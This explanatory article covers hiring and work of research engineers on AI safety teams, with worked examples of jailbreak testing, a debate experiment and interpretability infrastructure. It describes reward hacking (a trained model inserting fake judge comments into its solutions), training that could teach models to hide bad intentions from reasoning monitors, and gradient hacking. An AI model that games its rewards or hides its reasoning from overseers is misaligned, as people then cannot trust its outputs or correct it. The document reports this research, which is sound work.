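# Demand for Research Engineers in AI Safety Teams at Frontier Laboratories and Government Institutes

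## What research engineers do and who hires them for AI safety

A research engineer builds and runs the code, experiments and computing systems that a research project needs, and often helps decide what to research. AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Research engineers in this field write software that tests a model on thousands of tasks, or that trains a model to misbehave so that colleagues can study the result. Most work for the companies that build the most capable models, government institutes that test those models, or non-profit research groups.

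### An ordinary week

A research engineer on an AI safety team might help test how well a chatbot resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists tools for testing machine-written jailbreaks among the typical projects in its job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

On Monday the team meets and picks the attacks to try first. The engineer then starts writing a script that asks one model to write jailbreaks, sends each one to the chatbot and saves every reply. Nobody can read ten thousand replies, so a second script has to score them. By Tuesday evening both scripts work on twenty examples, and the engineer starts the full run on a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run large models). On Wednesday morning a third of the replies are blank because the connection timed out, so the engineer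 fixes the problem and runs everything again. On Thursday the scores look alarming, but the engineer reads a hundred replies by hand and finds that the scoring script has been counting some polite refusals as successful attacks. On Friday the engineer corrects the figures, writes a page of notes and argues with a colleague about what to test next.

Real accounts are similar. *What is it like doing AI safety work* reports interviews that a project at the organisation Nonlinear held with ten safety researchers around 2022. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, said he had meetings three days a week and that the company tried to keep the other two days free of them. In the meetings he and his colleagues discussed which experiments to run next and whether the code needed reworking. Some of his experiments required new data from human contractors, so he had to decide how to collect it, build the interface,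 and check that the contractors understood the task. For others he already had the data, and he changed algorithms and settings to improve the results. Ethan Perez, another of the ten, liked to write something during the day, run it overnight and revise it the next morning. Getting a project to work took him one to six months, unless he gave up and changed direction.

The interviewers point out that their ten interviewees were not a random sample, and the working day has changed since the interviews. The AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, now expects its technical staff to delegate work to AI agents. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (deadline 7 June 2026) requires every applicant to be able to build and supervise agents and check the quality of the agents' work.

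A product software engineer would recognise most of the tools in this week, but the purpose would be less familiar. Product engineers build features for customers, and they succeed when the features work and keep working. *A Day in the Life of an AI Engineer*, a personal guide rather than a survey, describes one such day at a 22-person start-up, in which the engineer makes small changes, runs automated tests on each, decides which users get the new version and spends an hour watching costs. A safety research engineer also makes small changes and tests them, but the goal is to answer a question. Finding that a defence does not work can be a good week's result. *Week 8*, a set of course notes from the MIT student group MAIA, teaches newcomers to choose experiments by how much information they will gain. The non-profit laboratory FAR.AI writes in *Research Engineer* that it explores promising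 directions and scales up only those with high potential for impact. Much research code is therefore used only briefly.

Some of the code has to last, though. An evaluation system that a whole institute relies on needs the same care as a commercial product, and the AI Security Institute asks its research engineers for production-quality Python. The institute also publishes some of its software for outsiders to use, which raises the standard further. After releasing Inspect, its evaluation toolkit, it released more of the code behind its tests in June 2026.

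### From whiteboards to experiments

The research engineer's job in AI safety is fairly new. Alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, used to consist mostly of mathematics and philosophy. Researchers reasoned about how a very capable agent would behave because nobody had one to test. In *What is it like doing AI safety work*, Alex Turner described one such question, how an AI that wanted diamonds might improve itself, which a person can work on with a whiteboard and no computer.

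Large language models gave researchers something to experiment on. Anthropic now lists a typical project as training language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and measuring how well they succeed. The underlying worry is close to the older one, that a capable system might work around its constraints, but testing it this way requires training runs, a cluster and somebody who can keep both going. Turner, who had specialised in theory, also turned to coding and experiment design. On a day of experiments, he spent about six hours writing code.

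Employers describe the shift from theory to experiments in similar terms. Anthropic views AI research as "an empirical science" with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government promised to move the discussion on from "the speculative and philosophical". Geoffrey Irving recalls in *Why I joined AISI* that tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards made up most of the institute's technical work when he arrived in April 2024. Theoretical work continued, and Irving went on to spend most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. But teams that run experiments need engineers all the time, far more than theorists do.

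### The employers

Frontier laboratories are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. The leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety teams look for dangers in the models and ways to reduce them, while other teams make the models more capable or turn them into products. At Anthropic, the Alignment Science group's topics include supervising models that outperform people, keeping a model harmless in unfamiliar or hostile situations, building deliberately misaligned models for study, assessing new models before release, and investigating whether models could have moral status.

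Much of this work involves evaluations. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The UK government set out four areas for its early tests:

- whether a model could help someone commit a serious crime or build a weapon;
- what harm it might do to society, for instance through manipulation;
- how well its safeguards hold against a determined attacker;
- whether it could escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

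One evaluation of the first type has a model attack a simulated company network. The full attack takes 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. A good result on such a test does not certify a model as safe, and the UK government stated from the start that its institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

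A government AI institute is a public body that evaluates advanced models and does related research to give the state its own technical knowledge. The UK government's reasons for having one were that outsiders cannot verify the tests companies run on their own models, and that tests bearing on national security draw on knowledge only governments hold. The British institute is not a regulator. It hires research engineers for several teams. Its advertisements in summer 2026 included *Research Engineer*, on the effects of AI on society, and *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, as well as the June post on how far evaluators can trust what they observe in models. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, according to The New York Times.

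Non-profit organisations also employ research engineers, on a smaller scale. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, describes the job in its posting *Research Engineer* as running experiments on language models, building the tools to train and test them, and turning the results into publishable research.

The British and American institutes have both changed their names, and older documents use the old ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Safety Institute Blueprint*, the British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Donelan (2023) told a parliamentary committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October 2023. It launched on 2 November, at the end of an international summit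 at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. He explained in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the institute dealt with serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not with free speech or deciding what counts as bias.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It dates from the same summit (IET, *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*) and was first called the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). In autumn 2026 it was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and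 Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (NIST, page of that title). This was presumably because Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to stop writing "artificial intelligence" in their official communications (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). The new name was in use by 12 October (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

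### What "demand" can mean

Demand for research engineers can mean that employers have many open positions, that they offer high pay, that they take a long time to fill each position, or that important safety work goes undone for lack of people. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Open posts are the easiest to count because employers publish them, but an advertisement shows only that an employer intends to hire, not that it has hired or will. FAR.AI posted its *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* when it wanted to stay small. It was interviewing only exceptional candidates and invited everyone else to register for a role that might open later, so counting this advertisement as an ordinary vacancy would overstate demand. A count can also understate demand, because one advertisement may cover several posts. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement sought both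 engineers and scientists, at a range of experience levels, and did not give the number of places. Anthropic has used the same description of its Alignment Science role in a second posting, which could be another vacancy or the same one listed twice.

Job titles make safety jobs even harder to count. Anthropic also advertises for research engineers on the team that trains its production models, and a search by title alone would count that job as safety work. Counts of advertisements exclude people a laboratory recruits privately, through a former colleague or a training programme.

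Pay is better evidence than an advertisement of how much an employer wants somebody, because advertising costs almost nothing. The published figures still need careful reading. The AI Security Institute advertised a range of £65,000 to £145,000 in June 2026, but expected to hire at a level paying £85,000 to £95,000, or one level higher for an exceptional candidate. Anthropic offered a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000 in an undated advertisement, which must be from 2025 or later because it mentions Claude 4 models. That salary excludes equity, which can be worth a great deal when the company is growing fast.

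A more basic problem with pay is that it depends on what an employer can afford as well as how much it needs engineers. A government institute may need an engineer as badly as a laboratory does but be unable to match the laboratory's offer. A laboratory may pay its safety engineers well mainly because its own product teams and its competitors would otherwise hire them.

The time to fill a post is the gap between the day an employer opens it and the day somebody accepts. A long gap suggests that suitable people are scarce, but it can have other causes, and outsiders rarely know either date. At one stage the AI Security Institute assessed applications on a rolling basis and advised people to apply as soon as possible, so outsiders could not tell from this when it filled a post. Its advertisements of summer 2026 give deadlines, but after the deadline a candidate may face six stages, from a CV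 review to an interview with senior leaders, and must pass a criminal record check and basic security clearance before starting. Such a procedure can leave a post empty for months even if good applicants are plentiful. An employer may also choose to wait for someone outstanding, as FAR.AI did, while one that lowers its standards will fill posts quickly even during a real shortage.

Of the four, work left undone (experiments that nobody runs and models that nobody tests properly) comes closest to what matters for safety, but it is also the hardest to measure. Any research lead can think of ten more experiments, but ideas without a budget create no jobs. Even where work is clearly going undone, a lack of engineers may not be the cause. In the autumn of 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described CAISSI as an office that had no permanent leader and had stopped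 publishing its research. More engineers alone would not have restarted publication. The New York Times reported that developers do not tell the British institute's researchers how they train their leading models. Hiring more engineers would not enable the institute to do analysis that depends on that information.

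## How a safety experiment turns into engineering work

Anthropic's 2024 advertisement for alignment engineers, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, lists six typical projects. The same six appear, barely changed, in the company's 2026 version, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, posted on 30 June. One is to run "multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments to test out techniques like AI Debate". Google DeepMind published an experiment of this kind in August 2026, in enough detail to follow it from the question to the result.

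### A debate experiment, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many tasks have no automatic check, so companies often use a second AI model as a judge to score the answers. The judge makes mistakes, and the model can learn to exploit them without getting any better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. One player answers the question, the other argues that the answer is wrong, and the judge reads both before giving a verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training a model on this game reduces reward hacking.

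The experiment first needed two models, with the weaker one as judge, because the long-term worry is about models that outperform whoever supervises them. The team chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to train and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, then checked that the judge was weaker by having it solve the problems itself. It got about 67% right on problems held back from training. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The engineer's job here is to get both models running on the cluster, pass the output of one to the other, and make sure neither changes by accident. If somebody updates the judge halfway through, the scores from before and after the update can't be compared.

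The data were mathematics problems similar to those in a hard American school competition, each with a known answer. The team split them at random, trained on one half and measured progress on the other. In the main runs, the team trained only on the judge's verdicts and used the known answers to see when the judge was wrong.

An engineer has to write the code that loads the problems, splits them and extracts the final answer from a page of working, and any of these steps can fail without raising an error. If the same problem ends up in both halves of the split, memorisation looks like skill. If the code that extracts answers accepts 0.5 but rejects 1/2, the model looks worse at mathematics than it is. Another of Anthropic's six projects, writing scripts that generate test questions about safety, has similar problems. A script can easily produce a thousand questions that are just fifty questions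 reworded, or questions whose phrasing gives away the desired answer.

Problems that are too easy also ruin the experiment, even if the code is good. In a similar 2026 study, Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team had to handicap the model by cutting its private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words).

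Training was the hardest part to build. A single model played both roles under different prompts: Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge gave its verdict eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. If she won six votes, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Ordinary reinforcement learning code assumes one player, so the software needed extra steps. It picked one turn at random, kept the earlier turns fixed, generated several alternatives for that turn, played each one through to a verdict, and adjusted the model only for that turn. A mistake in that code could reward Bob for something Alice wrote. The team also cut the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable.

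Even with working code, the game failed at first because the judge was biased towards long arguments. In early runs Bob's criticisms grew longer and longer, and he won on almost every problem. The team fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. They think debate training leads players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. A drawback of the limits is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

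The training code also has to control what the judge can see. Alice and Bob reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote. Companies keep a similar separation in commercial training, but it can fail. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that Anthropic disclosed, which exposed about 8% of its models' private reasoning to the scoring system. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Safety researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the reasoning affects the score, training can teach a model to leave those signs out.

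### Sampling, grading and checking

The next step after training is sampling, which means collecting enough outputs to measure anything. Suppose an engineer building Anthropic's tool for evaluating machine-written jailbreaks tries 50 attacks on each of 200 harmful requests against three versions of a chatbot. That produces 30,000 replies, and each needs at least one call to a grading model. The engineer has to send thousands of requests at once, retry the ones that fail, and save everything so that a crash does not mean starting again. Failures are rarely random, because long replies are more likely to time out. Successful jailbreaks often produce long replies, so a script that skips failed requests will make the chatbot look safer than it is.

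Grading the replies raises the question of how good the grader is. Kenton and colleagues measured their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the known answers:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of right answers the judge accepted, $b$ the wrong answers it accepted, $c$ the right answers it rejected, and $d$ the wrong answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The coefficient is more sensitive to reward hacking than the percentage of answers judged correctly. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those along with 5 wrong ones. It is correct 90% of the time and its coefficient is 0.73. If the judge later accepts all 75 right answers and 15 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 85%, but its coefficient falls to 0.58.

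Without Bob, the judge deteriorated badly. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, so anyone looking only at the reward would have thought training was going well. With Bob in the game, the judge's performance held up for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

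Debate raised Alice's peak only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between judge-based training and training on the known answers.

A two-point difference could easily come from chance or a mistake in the set-up, so much of the remaining work is checking. The team ran the version without Bob three times with different random starting points, and the debate version four times with different word limits and prompts. They estimated a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. An easy problem will produce a run of right answers whatever the method. The learning rate also needs checking, because a model that changes more slowly may take longer to learn how to fool a judge. The natural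 control is to train Alice alone at the same reduced rate.

Then the team repeated the experiment with changes. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to under fifty words, reward hacking began sooner. Giving Alice a chance to reply to Bob made up for much of the loss. They also told Alice to give wrong answers on purpose, but training overrode the instruction. Other ideas failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster reward hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her accuracy. Trying this many versions is practical only if an engineer has written the code so that a colleague can change the judge, the prompts or the number of turns in a settings file. Kenton and colleagues list the added software complexity among the drawbacks of debate.

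The published result is encouraging but narrow. It covers only mathematics, where right answers exist, but debate is meant for tasks where nobody already knows the right answer.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, and it runs into a different engineering problem, which is the amount of data. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Individual numbers in the list rarely mean anything by themselves, because the model seems to store many more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break the activations into more meaningful pieces, called features. It rebuilds each list of activations $x$ as a weighted sum:

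$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Each $w_i$ is the pattern of activations that belongs to one feature, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present, $b$ is a fixed starting point and $F$ is the number of features. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,\lVert w_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $\lambda$ is too low, hundreds or thousands of features are active for every word and nobody can interpret them. If it is too high, the copy leaves out too much.

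In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. Others responded to deception or to security flaws in code.

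The larger autoencoders had a higher share of "dead" features, which never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was 2% in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones, roughly 12 million against 2.7 million. The team expected better training procedures to reduce the share of dead features.

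Activations from the same document resemble one another, so engineers have to shuffle them or the autoencoder will learn patterns that come only from their order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how this simple task became a major problem as the dataset grew. At first the data fitted on a single GPU. When it no longer did, the team split the shuffle into many jobs, each of which read the whole dataset and wrote out its own share. That took hours, and later days. By the time of the team's October 2023 paper, which studied only a very small model, the dataset held 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

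The engineers solved this by shuffling in several passes, a method they adapted from a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street. Each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, a hundred files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, but that hundredth still needs shuffling. Further passes split it again until each piece fits in a computer's memory. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, three passes are enough to shuffle 100 terabytes, and they read 300 terabytes in total. Under the old method, a thousand jobs of the same size would each have read all 100 terabytes, for a total more than three hundred times as large.

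The team had a similar problem examining the results. To interpret a feature, a researcher needs examples of text that activate it strongly, weakly and in between. With millions of features and 100 million tokens of text, the examples for any one feature were scattered across the whole dataset. The engineers added a step that sorted the stored activations by feature, so that each job could read only what it needed. Looking at only the strongest examples would mislead researchers, because a feature can seem clear in its top ten and much vaguer in the rest.

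Anthropic acknowledged that none of this was new computer science. The team did not know at the start whether sparse autoencoders would work, so it built the simplest system that would do and improved it as results came in. It also predicted that engineering would be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability. That prediction comes from a recruitment post by a team of 18 that wanted at least five more senior engineers, but the shuffling example does support it.

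The work has changed since 2024. Anthropic's researchers have moved from finding single features to tracing how features combine to produce an answer, according to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, which also mentions collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). In August 2026 the company was hiring for a new infrastructure group within its interpretability team. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* asks for an engineer to build a secure environment where researchers can experiment directly on the company's most advanced models, and to divide computing time among them. Security matters more now because anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model. The engineer would also help turn research code into dependable tools for auditing models. The advertisement does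 not require research experience.

### The case for engineers, and an objection

The best-known argument that AI safety needs engineers, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021), is several years older than these examples. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 the year before. Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, thought it plausible that GPT-3 already had some of the problems of dangerous future systems, and that solving them there would help to solve them later. If so, safety researchers could test their ideas on it. But experiments on large models need hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size. Jones concluded that a shortage of excellent engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and he reported that several other organisations felt the same.

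Jones's main point was that research had changed. Traditionally, a researcher writes a rough prototype and engineers tidy it up afterwards. With large models, the prototype itself takes serious engineering, so engineers have to be there from the beginning. Jones suggested that people test themselves by asking whether they could add a feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. A year later, Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended the argument to web developers, designers and product managers.

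Jones was recruiting, so his report of a shortage deserves some caution. His explanation of why experiments need engineers is better supported. The debate experiment required someone who could rebuild a training system for two players, and interpretability work stalled for days at a time because of data shuffling.

However, a team can build a system well and still measure something that does not matter, and interpretability researchers have reason to worry about this. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell whether their features captured what the model was computing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review, calls for conceptual as well as practical improvements in the field's methods. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that Google DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because they had been of limited use for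 safety. If that judgement is right, faster shuffling would not have made them more useful.

A reader of Jones's post on the forum LessWrong said that some people thought OpenAI had increased the overall danger from AI, and asked why anyone should expect work at such laboratories to reduce it. Engineers who make experiments run faster could also make their employer's products more capable.

Jones conceded part of the first objection in advance, writing that experiments "are not and should never be the entirety of the field". Other defenders of the engineering approach reply that people seldom know which questions are good until they have tried them. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, by Hughes and Perez, reports that Ethan Perez, the researcher who liked to run experiments overnight, gives "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight when he assesses collaborators. Someone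 who can test an idea in a week can drop nine bad ones in the time a slower colleague spends on two or three. Anthropic's answer was to combine the two jobs. In 2024 it told applicants that it had no boundaries between engineering and research, so the person writing the code was also expected to question whether the experiment addressed the right problem.

Fast experiments help most when researchers can tell that an idea has failed. Kenton and colleagues could abandon their numbered-steps idea because they had the right answers and could see accuracy fall. If they had been training a model to summarise long documents, they would have had only the judge's scores, which also rise during reward hacking, and quick experiments would have led them to the wrong conclusion sooner. To catch the error, they would have needed an independent check, such as experts reading a sample of the summaries. An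 engineer can build the system that collects the experts' assessments, but somebody has to decide what the experts should look for.

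## How employers separate research engineers from research scientists

Employers have traditionally hired research scientists mainly to choose research questions, design studies and take responsibility for the conclusions. In AI safety, the division between scientists and engineers is loose. The British institute still defines two roles, Anthropic often advertises them as one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved from two titles towards one.

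### Who picks the question and who owns the code

The AI Security Institute gives the most explicit definition of the two roles in *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 30 September 2026. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) Scientists on this team typically lead technical direction by picking the questions, designing the experiments and taking responsibility for the conclusions. Engineers typically lead execution. They build the systems and code that let the experiments run at scale, and they are responsible for reliability, speed and reproducibility (getting the same result when an experiment is repeated). The institute says staff can combine the two kinds of work or alternate between them.

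Other teams at the AI Security Institute divide the roles slightly differently. In June 2026 the institute was hiring for its Model Transparency team, where scientists are responsible for the evidence from the experiment to the written report and engineers build tools that speed up everyone's work. It wanted people "along the spectrum" between the roles and asked applicants which one they leaned towards. The institute sought only engineers for its Societal Impacts team, but it expected them to help the scientists design experiments as well as run them.

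DeepMind's alignment teams had a similar spectrum in 2022. They expected scientists to have the most research experience and papers, software engineers to be best at designing and maintaining large programs, and research engineers to be in between. Research engineers could still propose and lead projects, and one had recently been the last author on a paper, a position that often goes to the project's supervisor.

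In 2025 Google DeepMind again advertised separate scientist and engineer posts. Rohin Shah, one of the safety team's leaders, did not distinguish between them when he explained how the team chose projects. Members could generally work on what they liked if they persuaded him that it might reduce the danger from AI and found enough colleagues to join. Managers assigned tasks somewhat more often in the part of the team that put Google's safety policy into practice. By 2026 Google DeepMind thought of the job as "member of technical staff", a single title for engineers and scientists, though some people would have more of an engineer's or a scientist's "flavour". Some of its posts depend more on engineering than on research experience, but it expects every researcher to be a fairly skilled engineer.

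OpenAI has changed its titles more than the others. In 2023 it advertised for both research engineers and research scientists on Superalignment, a team that studied how to make AI systems that are much smarter than humans follow human intent. According to *Research Engineer, Superalignment*, the engineers would write training code, run and analyse experiments independently, and help to decide which experiments came next. OpenAI labelled *AI Alignment* as a research engineer post but was seeking scientists for the same work. Its 2025 advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Alignment*, uses both titles.

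In 2026 most of OpenAI's safety posts were simply for a "researcher". In one of them, *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, one person designs demonstrations of how AI could go wrong, builds automated tools to test for those failures, and publishes the results. That person also mentors "engineers and researchers", so OpenAI evidently still has engineers who do not hold this title.

Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team*, stated in July 2025 that research and engineering hires all had the title "Member of Technical Staff", but the company still advertises jobs under more specific titles. Its alignment post, "Research Engineer / Scientist", is for somebody who contributes ideas, runs the experiments and helps write the papers, so the same person may choose a research question and be responsible for the code. A combined title can also cover a job that is mostly engineering. In Anthropic's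 *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts*, the main duty is to build infrastructure for other researchers, although the company also wants the person to produce new findings.

CAISI, the American centre, has used both approaches. Before its latest change of name, it advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" to take projects "from problem definition through delivery", which covers choosing the question as well as building the test. It recruited research engineers and scientists for its Agent Security team through a single notice, under which both would do original research, write maintainable code and help set the team's priorities.

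### What applicants have to show

Entry requirements differ more than the duties do. The table gives the main ones for seven posts.

| Post | What applicants have to show | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, scientist (June 2026) | Public work such as papers or blog posts; hands-on research with language models; research code; good judgement about what to study | Not mentioned |
| AI Security Institute, engineer (June 2026) | Public work such as papers or blog posts; production-quality Python; systems that support machine learning research | Not mentioned |
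| Google DeepMind, scientist (2025) | Research skill comparable to that of someone with a PhD | PhD not essential |
| Google DeepMind, engineer (2025) | Strong software engineering and some machine learning | PhD not expected |
| Anthropic, alignment engineer / scientist | Significant software, machine learning or research engineering experience; some part in empirical AI research | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience |
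| OpenAI, misalignment researcher (2026) | Four years in AI red-teaming, security or a related field; a strong record of papers, open-source projects or internal work | Postgraduate degree optional |
| CAISI, agent security engineer or scientist | One year of specialised experience in AI software, machine learning research or cybersecurity | Does not count |

CAISI, the American institute, has the strictest rule on degrees. It told applicants that they could qualify only through specialised experience, not education. A doctorate in machine learning therefore does not qualify an applicant by itself, but the research done for it might, because unpaid experience counts. Applicants must also show IT-related experience in four general skills, including customer service.

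No employer in the table requires a doctorate. According to *Shape how AI meets the world*, a later version of Anthropic's careers page, about half of the company's technical staff have one, and about half had no previous machine learning experience. Anthropic treats publications as a bonus for its alignment post, and the AI Security Institute does not mention them in its requirements for Societal Impacts engineers.

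Interviews test both research and engineering skills, even when the job titles are separate. In 2022, DeepMind's safety team said that scientists who worked mainly on concepts would still have a coding interview, and that it expected them to have some practical knowledge of machine learning. The team had no fixed pass mark. It could imagine hiring someone who did only reasonably well on machine learning and rather badly on coding, if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning. But it did not trust conceptual reasoning from people who knew very little about how AI systems behave in practice. Applicants for engineering posts had to answer questions on mathematics, statistics and machine learning, and sometimes had to derive results during the interview.

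In 2025 Google DeepMind gave an example of the conceptual questions it uses in interviews: would an AI assistant "gradient hack" if it learned about its own training? Gradient hacking means behaving in a way that steers how training changes the model. The question is too vague to have a correct answer, and the interviewer wants to see how the candidate handles the vagueness. A candidate who doesn't know the term can ask what it means.

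Coding interviews have since changed. In 2026 Google DeepMind let candidates use coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little human help) in every engineering interview, and expected most candidates who did not use them to fail. Anthropic has candidates write code live and lets them look things up, but they need to know basic syntax and standard libraries. The AI Security Institute puts scientists and engineers through the same stages, including a research interview and a technical assessment. CAISI invited applicants to answer four unscored written questions and made them certify that they had not used AI to write the answers. OpenAI does not describe the interviews for its misalignment job.

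### One project, divided two ways

An attacker may develop a jailbreak over many conversations, none of which looks alarming on its own. One sample project for the AI Security Institute's red team is to build a benchmark, or standard test, for software that reads conversations afterwards and looks for such attacks. Suppose two people work on the benchmark.

Under the institute's definition, the scientist starts with the question, such as whether a monitor catches more attackers when it reads all of a user's conversations together than when it reads each one separately. The scientist also decides what counts as developing a jailbreak and which harmless users to include, such as novelists and security students, whose questions can sound suspicious. The engineer writes software that simulates 1,000 users, 50 of them attackers, and passes their messages to the monitor in the right order. The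 engineer also makes sure a colleague can later repeat the test on a new monitor.

If the monitor flags 40 of the 50 attackers and 19 of the 950 harmless users, about two-thirds of the people it flags are attackers. But real attackers may be far rarer, and the scientist, who is responsible for the conclusion, has to allow for that. If 100 users in every million are attackers, the same monitor catches 80 of them and wrongly flags about 20,000 other people, so only about one flagged user in 250 is an attacker.

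Suppose the simulated attackers all send their messages unusually quickly, and the monitor detects them by their timing rather than by what they write. The engineer can see the timing in the code but may not realise that it undermines the result, while the scientist would realise this at once but may never read that part of the code. Because the flaw is both a software fault and a threat to the conclusion, each could assume that the other has checked for it.

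Two people who share the title "Research Engineer / Scientist" could divide the project differently. One would design and code the simulated users, including how attackers behave, and the other would handle the monitor and the scoring. The person who sets the timing would also have to justify it as part of the experiment, which makes a flaw in the timing easier to spot. However, nobody would be responsible by default for the final conclusion or for making the two halves run together, so the team's leader would have to assign those jobs to specific people. This arrangement also requires two people who can both design an experiment and build it, and they are harder to find than specialists.

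### Two titles or one

Separate titles let an employer tell applicants what standard they must meet. The AI Security Institute's red team defines two roles but gives one list of qualifications for both. Papers at leading machine learning conferences or journals are among the signs of a good fit, while extensive experience writing production-quality code is an optional extra. A strong engineer without papers might well decide not to apply. The institute's Model Transparency team avoids this problem by listing the requirements for each role separately.

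Promotion is another reason for a separate engineering track. USC Viterbi's *ISI builds a new career path for its research engineers* (2022) describes how the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute expanded its engineering track. Engineers hired at the lowest grade could be promoted only once, and those hired above it could not be promoted at all. The institute replaced this track with six ranks, from Research Engineer I to Principal Research Engineer. This example comes from a university institute rather than a frontier laboratory. The problem there was also that an existing separate title offered almost no room for promotion, which a single ladder open to everybody might also have solved.

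The case against separating the two roles is partly about status. In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) argues that research and engineering jobs at AI companies now overlap so much that employers should treat them as a continuum. He writes that scientists and engineers often do similar work, and that the main difference can be bureaucratic, with scientists ranked higher or paid more. Separate titles need not have this effect, and the AI Security Institute advertises the same pay levels for both. But when its red team was recruiting for both roles, it described the vacancies as open at "junior, senior, staff and principal research scientist levels", without saying where engineers would fit.

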